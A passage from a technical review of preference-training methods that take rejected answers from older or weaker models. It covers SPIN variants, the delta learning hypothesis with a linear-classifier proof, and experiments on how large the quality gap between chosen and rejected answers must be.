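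Having 14 answers to pick the worst from, instead of seven, is unlikely to be the only reason that negatives from the initial model helped. In the first round, the current model was still the initial model, so the method only added seven samples from the same source, and its win rate was just 0.6 points above that of ordinary self-rewarding. The lead grew to 4 points in the second round and 10 in the third, as the current model moved away from the initial one.

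Results for other students varied. The full method raised the win rate of Qwen 2.5 7B from 18.1% to 35.9%, but that of Llama 3.1 70B only from 32.9% to 33.7%. The win rate of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 3.4% to 8.2%, but its length-controlled win rate stayed at 3.4%, so this smallest student seems to have gained mainly by writing longer responses.

A frozen checkpoint can also keep SPIN's signal from vanishing. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, add the initial model's answer, $y_0$, to each pair of a dataset answer $y$ and an answer $y'$ from the last round. Their method, T-SPIN, minimises

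$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\Big) + w\,\ell\Big(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\Big)\Big], \qquad \ell(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$$

where $\alpha$ and $w$ are constants. The first term favours the dataset's answer over the last round's, as SPIN does. The second favours the last round's answer over the initial model's, and it still has something to teach when the last round's answers look just like the dataset's.

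The labels in T-SPIN's second term depend only on which version of the model wrote each answer, so if an early round makes the model worse at something, the term reinforces the decline. Wang, Sun and colleagues still report higher and steadier scores than with SPIN, and results comparable to SFT while using a quarter of the data. But T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so the old answers may not account for all of the improvement.

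### An older generation of models

A recent model may be better than every older model whose answers a developer has. Geng and colleagues tested whether these older answers are still useful. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which many models answer the same prompts and GPT-4 scores the answers. They removed every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

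This left 14 models, among them Alpaca 7B, Falcon 40B and three Llama 2 chat models. The best of them, Vicuna 33B, had a rating of 1091. Geng and colleagues' two students, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, had ratings of 1103 and 1176. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the 8B student to Vicuna 33B about 62% of the time, and the 3B student only slightly more than half the time.

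They trained each student on the resulting dataset, UltraFeedback-Weak, either with SFT on the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs. The averages cover eight benchmarks:

| Student | Training | MMLU (knowledge) | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 62.9 | 18.7 | 57.8 |
| | SFT | 61.8 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| | DPO | 64.0 | 22.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 71.8 | 24.9 | 63.9 |
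| | SFT | 65.7 | 8.9 | 56.1 |
| | DPO | 72.0 | 26.3 | 64.5 |

Imitating the older models made both students worse, and the stronger student lost more. DPO on the same answers made both slightly better, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the difference between the two answers in each pair. The 8B student gained only 0.6 points, and part of that gain could come from picking the best run among the eight combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ they tried.

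The experiment shows that outdated answers can be useful, but it doesn't test whether age alone can determine which answer to reject, because it used GPT-4's scores for that. Xu and colleagues' pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT answers come closer to this test, but GPT-4 was also far stronger than their student model.

### Human judgments of successive snapshots

Human raters can compare two versions without assuming that the newer one is better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected its Helpful and Harmless data while its models were still changing. Crowdworkers compared replies for helpfulness in three batches:

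| Source of the replies | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| An initial 52B model | 44,000 |
| The same model, showing the best of several samples (usually 16) as scored by a preference model | 52,000 |
| A succession of models trained with RLHF | 22,000 |

For the last batch of data, Bai and colleagues updated the models roughly once a week for about five weeks. They often ran several snapshots at once, so the two replies a crowdworker compared could come from different versions. If the crowdworker preferred the older version's reply, the newer version's reply would become the negative.

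These votes also gave each snapshot a rating like those on Chatbot Arena. Suppose that one week's training raises the rating by 50 points. People would then prefer the new snapshot's reply about 57% of the time, so always labelling the older reply as rejected would contradict them in about 43 of every 100 pairs. In Geng and colleagues' data, labelling by size disagreed with GPT-4o in about 20 of every 100 pairs. It is therefore much more important to have a judge check negatives from last week's model than negatives from a model half the size.

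Bai and colleagues kept updating the models because they wanted examples of better replies. Their preference models became less accurate when both replies in a pair were good, partly because such replies are harder to tell apart and partly because the data contained few such pairs. Newer snapshots supplied more of them. Crowdworkers preferred the models trained on the fresh data, and a controlled comparison with the same amount of data supported this result. Bai and colleagues note that crowdworkers may also have become better at the task during the project.

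Rejected answers from an old version of the model are easier to tell apart from the chosen ones. Using a recent version instead shows what separates a good answer from a slightly better one.

### When the older version was better

A newer model can be better on average and still fail at things its predecessor could do. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and counted negative flips, which are questions the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong.

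Qwen 3 gets wrong a school maths problem that its predecessor, Qwen 2.5, solves. Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen 2.5 calculates her weekly income as $7,425. Qwen 3 gives $2,925, which is the total for one weekday plus Saturday. If a developer treated the older model's answer as rejected and the newer model's as preferred, DPO would train the student to prefer the wrong total.

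Updated models often fail problems that their older versions solved. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each updated model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its old version had solved. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since Sheng and Lu took only one answer per problem from each model.

*MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates above 60% for some updates and tasks. Flips were more frequent when the new version was only slightly better. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that even very small changes in training can cause flips in text classifiers.

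The effect on labels depends on how many problems the update fixes for each one it breaks. Suppose that the old version solves 50 of 100 problems and that the new version fails on eight of those. Only pairs with exactly one correct answer can teach the student which answer is right:

| Problems the new version solves | Only the new version is right | Only the old version is right | Share of these pairs with the wrong label |
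|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 38 | 8 | 17% |
| 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| 52 | 10 | 8 | 44% |

The table assumes a constant number of flips. If small updates cause more flips, as *MUSCLE* found, the true result is worse than the last row shows. An old version that is far behind the student is therefore a safer source of negatives than a recent one.

The errors also tend to be concentrated in particular skills. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their smaller models' scores on a wide range of benchmarks, while their 13B and 52B models mostly improved. A developer who always rejected the smaller models' pre-RLHF answers would often reject the better ones. The same would be true of Llama 3.1 8B, which scores almost 8 points lower after SFT on UltraFeedback-Weak.

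An older version may also be better at keeping answers short. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, self-rewarding made the student's answers 42% longer than the initial model's, and the full method made them 56% longer. The extra length under the full method may come from rejecting the old model's shorter answers, which is the same problem as in Olmo 3's data.

No published experiment appears to have trained a student on pairs that reject an older version's correct answers and then checked whether the student loses the corresponding skill. The nearest evidence comes from a smaller model instead of an older one. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer a 3B model's answers to its own, the 8B model's average score fell by 0.7 points. That experiment reversed every label, whereas rejecting an older version's answers might reverse most of the labels for one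 skill and leave the average almost unchanged.

Developers can reduce the risk by checking the old answer before they reject it, as the scoring step in Temporal Self-Rewarding does. They can also alter the answer to make sure it is wrong. *PORT* (2024), which uses a small model to write faulty reasoning steps, warns that some of them may be valid and that training against them might hurt the model being trained. One of its remedies is to change the digits in each step.

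Dropping only the pairs that are likely to be flips would take fewer resources. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could identify them. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple maths. For harder maths and code, adding a measure of how much the update had changed the probabilities of the answer's tokens helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every update, so a developer would have to test the filter on each new pair of versions.

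## Why the difference between two weak models can teach a stronger one

When smaller or older models write both answers in a pair, even the chosen answer may be no better than what the student would write. SFT on the chosen answers tends to make the student worse, but DPO on the pairs can improve it, as it did when Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3 students on UltraFeedback-Weak.

### The delta learning hypothesis

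Geng and colleagues account for this with the delta learning hypothesis, named after the quality gap, or delta, between the two responses. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever measure the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$ that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than the student's current level, so SFT on it makes the student worse or at best does not help.
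2. Preference training on the pair lifts the student above the quality of the chosen response.

The intuition is that the difference between the two answers indicates a direction of improvement, and a student already better than both can still move further in that direction.

The hypothesis requires only that such pairs exist, so a dataset with a quality gap that fails to improve a student does not refute it. It does not specify how to measure the gap. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the difference in ability between two generators from the difference in quality between the two responses in one pair. The definition above concerns single pairs, but developers who label responses by model size control only the generators.

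### Three bold sections preferred to two

Quality is hard to measure, so Geng and colleagues first tested the idea with a trait that a program can count. They let $\mu$ be the number of bold section headings in a response. Each prompt asked for bold sections, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote responses with an exact number of them. The same model was also the student. It writes 5.9 sections on average when the prompt doesn't specify a number, so by this measure a response with three sections is worse than its average response.

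| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Sections the student writes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three sections made the student write fewer sections. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three sections and the rejected one had two made it write 81, far more than any response in the data. Reversing the labels had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of sections changed almost nothing, so the increase came from the difference between the responses.

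The DPO loss doesn't favour writing more than three sections. It only compares responses with three sections to responses with two, so a student that always wrote exactly three could satisfy it just as well. The other 78 sections must come from the way the network generalises. Perhaps the easiest way to make three headings more likely than two is to make bold text more likely everywhere.

The student's 81 sections scored very well on the chosen measure, but it put nearly every word in bold, and its answers became unreadable. The pairs had trained it to add sections without showing how many were enough. SFT on responses with nine sections also overshot, but by much less.

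### An 8B model's answers preferred to a 3B model's

The second experiment by Geng and colleagues concerns general quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a 3B model from the Llama 3.2 series answered the same 50,000 prompts. The researchers then used DPO to train the 8B model, the student, to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. Since the student had written every chosen response, none could be better than its current level.

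| Training of the 8B model | GSM8K (school maths) | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard | Average of 8 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 78.2 | 72.7 | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 82.9 | 76.3 | 72.1 | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 84.2 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 83.4 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 63.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points is small. About half of it comes from IFEval, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell. Geng and colleagues also tried eight combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ and kept the one with the best score on GSM8K, which is part of the average. The comparison with reversed labels is better evidence. Both DPO students were trained on the same prompts and answers, and the one whose labels were not reversed scored 1.1 points higher.

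Most of the training signal probably came from the 3B model's answers. If the chosen responses had been random samples from the student, their gradients would have cancelled out on average in the first step, for the same reason that the gradients from SPIN's negatives do. Only the push away from the 3B model's answers would have remained. The cancellation isn't exact here because both models generated their answers by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step.

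### Preferring one wrong answer to another

The idea faces a harder test when the chosen response is plainly incorrect. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on pairs in which both answers were wrong but one was closer to the truth. One task was to find the shortest route through a network. If the shortest route has length 4, an answer of length 5 is wrong, but less wrong than one of length 6.

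The student wrote ten answers to each problem, and Yao and colleagues threw out the correct ones. GPT-4o then graded the rest for correctness without seeing the solution. In the most successful version, they kept only the 10% of pairs whose grades differed most, and ran DPO on 4,000 of them. For comparison, they trained other students on pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Task | Correct before training | After wrong-over-wrong pairs | After right-over-wrong pairs |
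|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 14.2% | 29.2% | 15.3% |
| Filling three linked blanks with facts | 55.5% | 58.4% | 80.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Short biographies | 2.7% | 7.5% | – |

The student found the shortest route twice as often after training only on wrong routes. On the factual fill-in-the-blank questions, though, right answers helped far more. Part of the reason for the difference may be that pairs ranking a right answer over a wrong one exist only for problems the student sometimes solves. It seldom solved the route problems, so those pairs would have come mostly from the easy ones.

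Even when Yao and colleagues counted only the largest differences, GPT-4o's grades picked the better of two wrong answers only about 71% of the time. Yet training on labels computed from the true solutions worked no better, and on routes it did worse, at 18.2%. Those pairs included both small and large differences, so a large difference may matter more than a perfectly accurate label.

These results support the idea that a pair can teach more than its better answer contains, with some reservations. GPT-4o is much stronger than the student, and some of GPT-4o's knowledge may have reached the student through the labels. Each test set had at most about 60 questions. When Yao and colleagues tested the students on two related tasks that were not in their training, the wrong answers came closer to the truth, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on average.

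### A proof for linear classifiers

Geng and colleagues also prove that training on differences works in a much simpler setting, where the model is a linear classifier. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The correct label is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x \rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of length one. Every model is a vector $\theta$ that labels inputs by the same rule. Its accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$:

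$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta, \theta^*)$$

A model that points in the same direction as $\theta^*$ is always correct, and one perpendicular to it is correct half the time.

Two teachers, $\theta_w$ and $\theta_l$, play the part of the generators. Each labels every input. The more accurate teacher's label, $y_w$, is always the chosen one and the other teacher's label, $y_l$, is always rejected, just as under the size heuristic. The student gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$, and training minimises

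$$-\big(\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is $(y - \sigma(\langle \theta, x \rangle))\,x$. Subtracting the gradient for the rejected label $y_l$ from the gradient for the chosen label $y_w$ cancels the $\sigma$ term and leaves an update of $(y_w - y_l)\,x$. This update is zero when the two teachers agree on an input, and otherwise moves the student towards the chosen teacher's label.

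To find the average update, take one teacher at a time. The average of $y\,x$ covers only the inputs that this teacher labels 1, which are half of all inputs. At right angles to the teacher's vector, positive and negative values cancel out. Along the vector, the average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The average update is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,v, \qquad v = \frac{\theta_w}{\|\theta_w\|} - \frac{\theta_l}{\|\theta_l\|}$$

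The student moves in a straight line, towards the better teacher and away from the worse one.

Whether this helps depends on how the move changes the student's angle to $\theta^*$. Let the student and both teachers have length one, and split each vector into a part along $\theta^*$ and a remainder $e$, which is its error. The student, for example, is $\theta_0 = \alpha_0 \theta^* + e_0$. A small move along $v$ changes the student's cosine at the rate $\langle v, \theta^* \rangle - \alpha_0 \langle v, \theta_0 \rangle$, where the subtracted term removes the part of the move that only makes the student's vector longer. Substituting the split vectors gives

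$$\kappa = (\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\; e_w - e_l \rangle$$

Training helps if $\kappa$ is positive. The first term is the useful signal. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than the student, and it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second term is noise, and it does harm when the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own error.

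### A student with 80% accuracy

Geng and colleagues give the case of an 80% accurate student with teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. The angles to $\theta^*$ are 36, 54 and 72 degrees, and the cosines are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309. The useful term is

$$(0.588 - 0.309)(1 - 0.809^2) \approx 0.096$$

If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the noise is as likely to help as to hurt, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. Here its typical size is about $0.594/\sqrt{d-1}$. Treating it as normally distributed gives the share of teacher pairs for which $\kappa$ is positive:

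| Dimensions | Typical size of the noise | Share of teacher pairs that help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | About 69% |
| 100 | 0.060 | About 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | Over 99.9% |

Geng and colleagues prove a more conservative bound, which guarantees that at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions, far fewer than the billions of parameters in a language model.

The student improves even though many of its labels can be wrong, because the wrong labels mostly cancel out. When the two teachers make unrelated errors, they disagree on about 44 of every 100 inputs, and the student learns only from these. The stronger teacher is right on 27 of them and the weaker one on 17, so nearly two in five of the labels the student learns from are wrong.

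But it improves very little. If the errors are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy changes as follows while it moves along $v$, with distance in multiples of its own length:

| Distance moved | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.08 | 80.2% |
| 0.16 | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% |
| 1 | 71.2% |
| Very far | 57.0% |

As with the bold sections, following the difference between the teachers helps only up to a point. The best possible gain is 0.2 points. After that, the student picks up the teachers' errors faster than it improves, and it ends up worse than either teacher. Geng and colleagues avoid this in their proof by stopping training early, about a fifth of the way to the best point in this example.

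### When the models share errors

The proof that most teacher pairs help assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. This assumption is doubtful for language models, because many of them learn from the same web pages and models in one family share much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing models from different developers doesn't remove the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

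Unrelated errors would not explain the experimental results anyway. In the example above, a student that imitated the 70% teacher could reach 81.8% if training stopped at the right moment, because two classifiers with unrelated errors correct each other's mistakes. SFT would then beat preference training comfortably, but in the experiments on weak chosen responses, it made the student worse.

The assumption that the models share errors fits the results better. The noise term depends on $e_w - e_l$, so an error that both teachers make to the same degree cancels. SFT subtracts nothing, so it reinforces every error that the student shares with the chosen teacher. The next table applies the formula for $\kappa$ to the same three models. "Overlap" is the cosine between a teacher's error and the student's, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they point the same way. The last two columns give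 the initial rate of change of the student's cosine, and a negative rate means it gets worse.

| Overlap with chosen teacher | Overlap with rejected teacher | SFT on chosen labels | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.203 | +0.096 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.028 | +0.137 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.028 | −0.044 |

When each teacher's errors have an overlap of 0.6 with the student's, SFT hurts and preference training helps, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts. Preference training can therefore work even when both teachers share the student's errors. It reinforces those errors when the chosen teacher shares many more of them than the rejected teacher does.

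*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. A 3B generator may therefore share more of an 8B student's errors than a 1.5B generator does. If so, the preference pairs would correct mistakes that only the 1.5B model makes and could reinforce those that the 3B and 8B models share. Consistent differences in style between two generators, which *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines, also violate the assumption that noise is random.

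### Subtracting a small model from its trained self

Two versions of one small model, from before and after preference training, should share nearly all their errors. Subtracting one from the other would leave mostly what the training changed. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, transferred such a difference to a larger model. They first trained a small model with DPO, and then trained the large one towards

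$$\pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the large model at the start and the fraction compares the two versions of the small one. This is Pan and colleagues' formula for the endpoint of DPO, with the trained small model as the source of chosen responses, the untrained one as the source of negatives, and $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$.

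The method, WSPO, needs no pairs, because it copies the difference directly. It takes a set of ordinary answers and measures how much more or less likely each became when the small model was trained. It then adjusts the large model until its own log-probabilities have changed by the same amount, divided by $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

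Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer. Even answers that a preference dataset marks as rejected can be used, since the training signal comes from how the small model's probabilities changed.

Zhu and colleagues tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests on which an LLM judge compares each answer with a reference model's. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the win rate of Qwen2 1.5B Instruct from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring the resulting change in that model's probabilities to Qwen2 7B Instruct raised the larger model's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, whereas training the 7B model directly with DPO on the same dataset left it at 39.3%. Transferring the change from a 0.5B model raised the 7B model's win rate to 45.0%, even though DPO had not improved the 0.5B model itself.

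Zhu and colleagues do not claim to know why the effect grows in the larger model, but they suggest that a small model may lack the capacity to use what it has learned. The multiplier probably contributes too. In a test on conversation, they set $\gamma$ to 0.1, which makes the large model's target change in log-probabilities ten times the small model's change. The large model may also be able to move much further in the same direction before its answers degrade badly.

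The transfer worked less well when it covered all of a model's training as an assistant. Zhu and colleagues took the difference between the raw and instruction-trained versions of the 1.5B model and applied it to a larger raw model, whose Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. They conclude that the larger model first needs good knowledge from SFT. This suggests that the difference between two weak models can change how a larger model uses what it knows but can't add much knowledge.

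### From classifiers to language models

The linear proof leaves out much of what happens in a language model. Its loss has no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the student learns, much like the loss that produced meaningless summaries for Rafailov and colleagues. The proof stops training early, which keeps the classifier from breaking down.

In the classifier, the update from a pair also doesn't depend on what the student has learned so far. A developer with several datasets could therefore mix them, or train on each separately and average the results, and get the same student on average. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, found that this isn't true of a language model. They trained Qwen3 8B on maths answers from three pairs of models, all weaker than the student: Llama 3.2 3B over 1B, Qwen3 4B over 1.7B, and DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B.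 For each pair, they trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the student while its original weights stay fixed.

The best single adapter raised the student's average on four reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points, and a merger of all three raised it by 6.8. The merger's larger gain fits the linear model, where errors from unrelated teacher pairs partly cancel out. With three pairs instead of one, the best accuracy in the earlier example would rise from 80.2% to 80.6%. But when Sun and colleagues trained one student on the mixed data, it did worse than with the best single pair. Training on the datasets one after another left the student worse than before training.

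Sun and colleagues also tested the method on questions that the student has to answer by searching for documents. There, SFT on the Qwen3 4B answers alone made the student worse, as the hypothesis predicts for weak chosen responses. Answers must also follow a strict format, and DPO cut the share that did from 97% to 83%. The share returned to 97% when they switched to ORPO, which combines a preference loss with SFT on the chosen response.

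The classifier can't fail in this way because it has only two labels. When its teachers disagree, one of them must be right, and any probability the student takes from one label goes to the other. A language model has many possible answers to a prompt, so both answers in a pair can be wrong, and training can move probability from both to a third answer that is worse than either.

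## How large the quality gap must be and what it teaches

The delta learning hypothesis doesn't specify how much the two answers in a pair must differ in quality. Researchers have investigated this by changing the models that generate the answers, or by replacing one answer in each pair, and then training the same student model again.

### Matching Tülu 3

Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on each of their three datasets from small models. The table compares the resulting models with one trained on the original Tülu 3 data.

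| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model pair's lead of 0.4 points over the Tülu 3 data comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where the student trained on the pair scored 36.1 and the student trained on the Tülu 3 data scored 32.8. On the other ten benchmarks, the two students are level on average. The result also held for a different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with answers from the same two Qwen models and to 54.8 with the data its developers had made using stronger models.

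The Qwen 3B model is about as good as the student on average but much better at some tasks. For example, it scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's 31.2. The next table therefore splits the benchmarks by whether the model that generated the chosen responses outscores the student.

| Pair | Benchmarks where the chosen generator is better | Student's average gain on these | Student's average gain on the rest |
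|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 7 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 4 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 1 (MATH) | 8.7 | 1.4 |

The last column supports the hypothesis, because the student improved even where the chosen generator was no better. With the Llama pair, the student's GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although the Llama 3B model scores only 75.7. But about 85% of the best pair's total gain comes from the seven benchmarks where the 3B model was ahead, so the student may have learned a good deal directly from the chosen answers. Some of the difference may also arise because the student had more room to improve on MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, where it started with low scores.

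### Twenty-one pairs of Qwen models

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which make 21 possible pairs. Geng and colleagues built a size-labelled dataset from each pair and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on each one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the quality gap for a pair was the difference between the two models' average scores.

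The student's score rose as the quality gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data falls on the same curve, even though its developers built it very differently. Both that dataset and the 3B-over-1.5B pairs have gaps above 0.55, which helps explain why they work equally well.

A gap of 0.55 is small on a five-point scale. The 3B model's answers average 3.98, so the 1.5B model's must average less than about 3.4. An average gap of 0.55 could mean that nearly every chosen answer is about half a point better, or that a little over a quarter are two points better and the rest are no better. A model might learn different things from these two datasets, but they would be at the same point on the curve.

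Three pairs don't fit the curve:

- **1.5B over 0.5B** helped, but less than its gap would predict. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is because the 1.5B model is much weaker than the student.
- **72B over 32B and 72B over 14B** left the student worse than before training, which no other pair did. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training.

The 72B model is the strongest of the seven, so the two harmful datasets contain some of the best chosen answers in the experiment. Good chosen answers alone were not enough to prevent harm. Geng and colleagues leave open which properties of a pair matter besides the size of the quality gap.

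Another comparison used the most successful pairing for each model that generated chosen answers. The student gained more when the chosen answers came from the 3B model than from the 1.5B model, but larger generators added little further gain. The quality of the chosen answers therefore seems to matter only up to the student's own level. The comparison even favours the large models, because the best pairing was picked from six possible partners for the 72B model, two for the 3B model and only one for the 1.5B model.

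SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and stronger models produced larger gains. Even SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen responses. But Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been fine-tuned on human-written and GPT-4o answers, which may have left further SFT with less to add.

### A wider gap for a reasoning model

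In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues at Capital One tested whether the same holds for models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained Nemotron 8B on 16,500 maths problems. SFT on answers from s1-7B, a weaker reasoning model, made Nemotron worse. DPO that preferred those answers to ones from s1-3B improved it about as much as DPO on answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 whose correctness a program had checked.

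They then kept s1-3B as the source of the rejected answers and took the chosen answers from better and better models. A judge model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The table gives the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on three of them: whether each step follows from the one before, whether the arithmetic is right, and how little of the text is padding.

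| Chosen generator | Step coherence | Computational precision | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron 4B | 1.77 | 1.56 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron 8B | 2.01 | 1.71 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron 49B | 2.08 | 1.69 | 1.34 |

The student's maths scores barely depended on which model generated the chosen responses, but its scores in science and code, which were not in the training data, improved steadily. Lee and colleagues think the student was already too good at maths to gain much more, and credit the wider gap for the improvement elsewhere.

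The design can't establish that, because the rejected generator is fixed and every increase in the gap is also an increase in the quality of the chosen answers. The gap in step coherence and precision is also nearly the same in the last three rows, while the generators differ widely. Nemotron 49B scores 77.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, and 27.7 on a coding benchmark, compared with the student's 57.7 and 12.1. Its answers could simply have shown the student better ways to reason. A cleaner test would hold the chosen answers fixed and make only the rejected ones worse.

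### Right and wrong answers in every combination

The quality gap in maths could be nothing more than the difference between a correct final answer and an incorrect one. To find out, Lee and colleagues took answers to 3,500 problems from a single model, Nemotron 4B, and built four datasets:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Student's average in science |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.3 |
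| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.1 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.7 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.6 |

In maths, all four types of pair raised the student's average score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Preferring correct to incorrect answers worked best, and preferring one incorrect answer to another worked worst. Even preferring incorrect answers to correct ones helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that the student learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning and less from whether the final answer is right.

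The problem with that reading is that one model wrote both answers in every pair. If chance decided which of two correct answers was chosen, there was no consistent gap in reasoning quality either. Preferring incorrect answers should, if anything, have done harm, as it did when Geng and colleagues reversed their labels. The gains of one or two points may therefore have come partly from something other than the gap. For example, Lee and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from the end of each training run, which tends to make any dataset look a little better than it is.

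They also tested whether a student needs all 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B answers by selecting the pairs with the largest gap on one criterion at a time. Training on 1,000 pairs raised the student's score on hard maths by up to 2.3 points. With 5,000 pairs, the score came within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full dataset, and some selections did slightly better than the full set.

Selecting by step coherence gave the most consistent results. But 87% of the top 1,000 pairs by step coherence are also in the top 1,000 by strategy coherence, which measures whether the overall plan makes sense, so the experiment provides little evidence about which criterion works better. A comparison with 5,000 random pairs would show how much the selection contributed, since a student that improves mostly from the first 1,000 pairs may not need careful selection.

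### Why the chosen answers might matter more

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO depends mostly on the quality of the chosen answers. They start from their formula for the endpoint of training, in which the student's final distribution is the reference model multiplied by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. DPO then behaves as if it were maximising the reward

$$\tilde r(x, y) = \log\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}$$

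minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The argument has three parts:

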